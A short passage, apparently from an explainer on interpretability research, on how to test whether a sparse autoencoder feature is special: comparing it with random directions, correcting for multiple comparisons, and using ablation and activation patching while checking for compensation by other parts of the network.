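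With 99 such directions, a feature that beats them all has a p-value of 0.01. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, about 164 would do this by chance if none were special, so the test also needs a correction for the number of features. Choosing what should stay the same is harder in a real network than in the example. Causal editing specifies this for facts about cities, but on that test, SAEs whose directions could move only partway from their random starts scored about as well as ordinary SAEs.

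Selective steering doesn't show that the network uses the feature on ordinary text. To test this, researchers can ablate the feature where it is naturally active, or replace its activation with one from another input, and make the same comparison with other directions. A feature may matter even if ablating it has no effect, because another part of the network may compensate. Zou and colleagues note that disabling an important repair gene may leave no signature for the same reason. Researchers can check for compensation in a network by ablating the feature together with others that might replace it.
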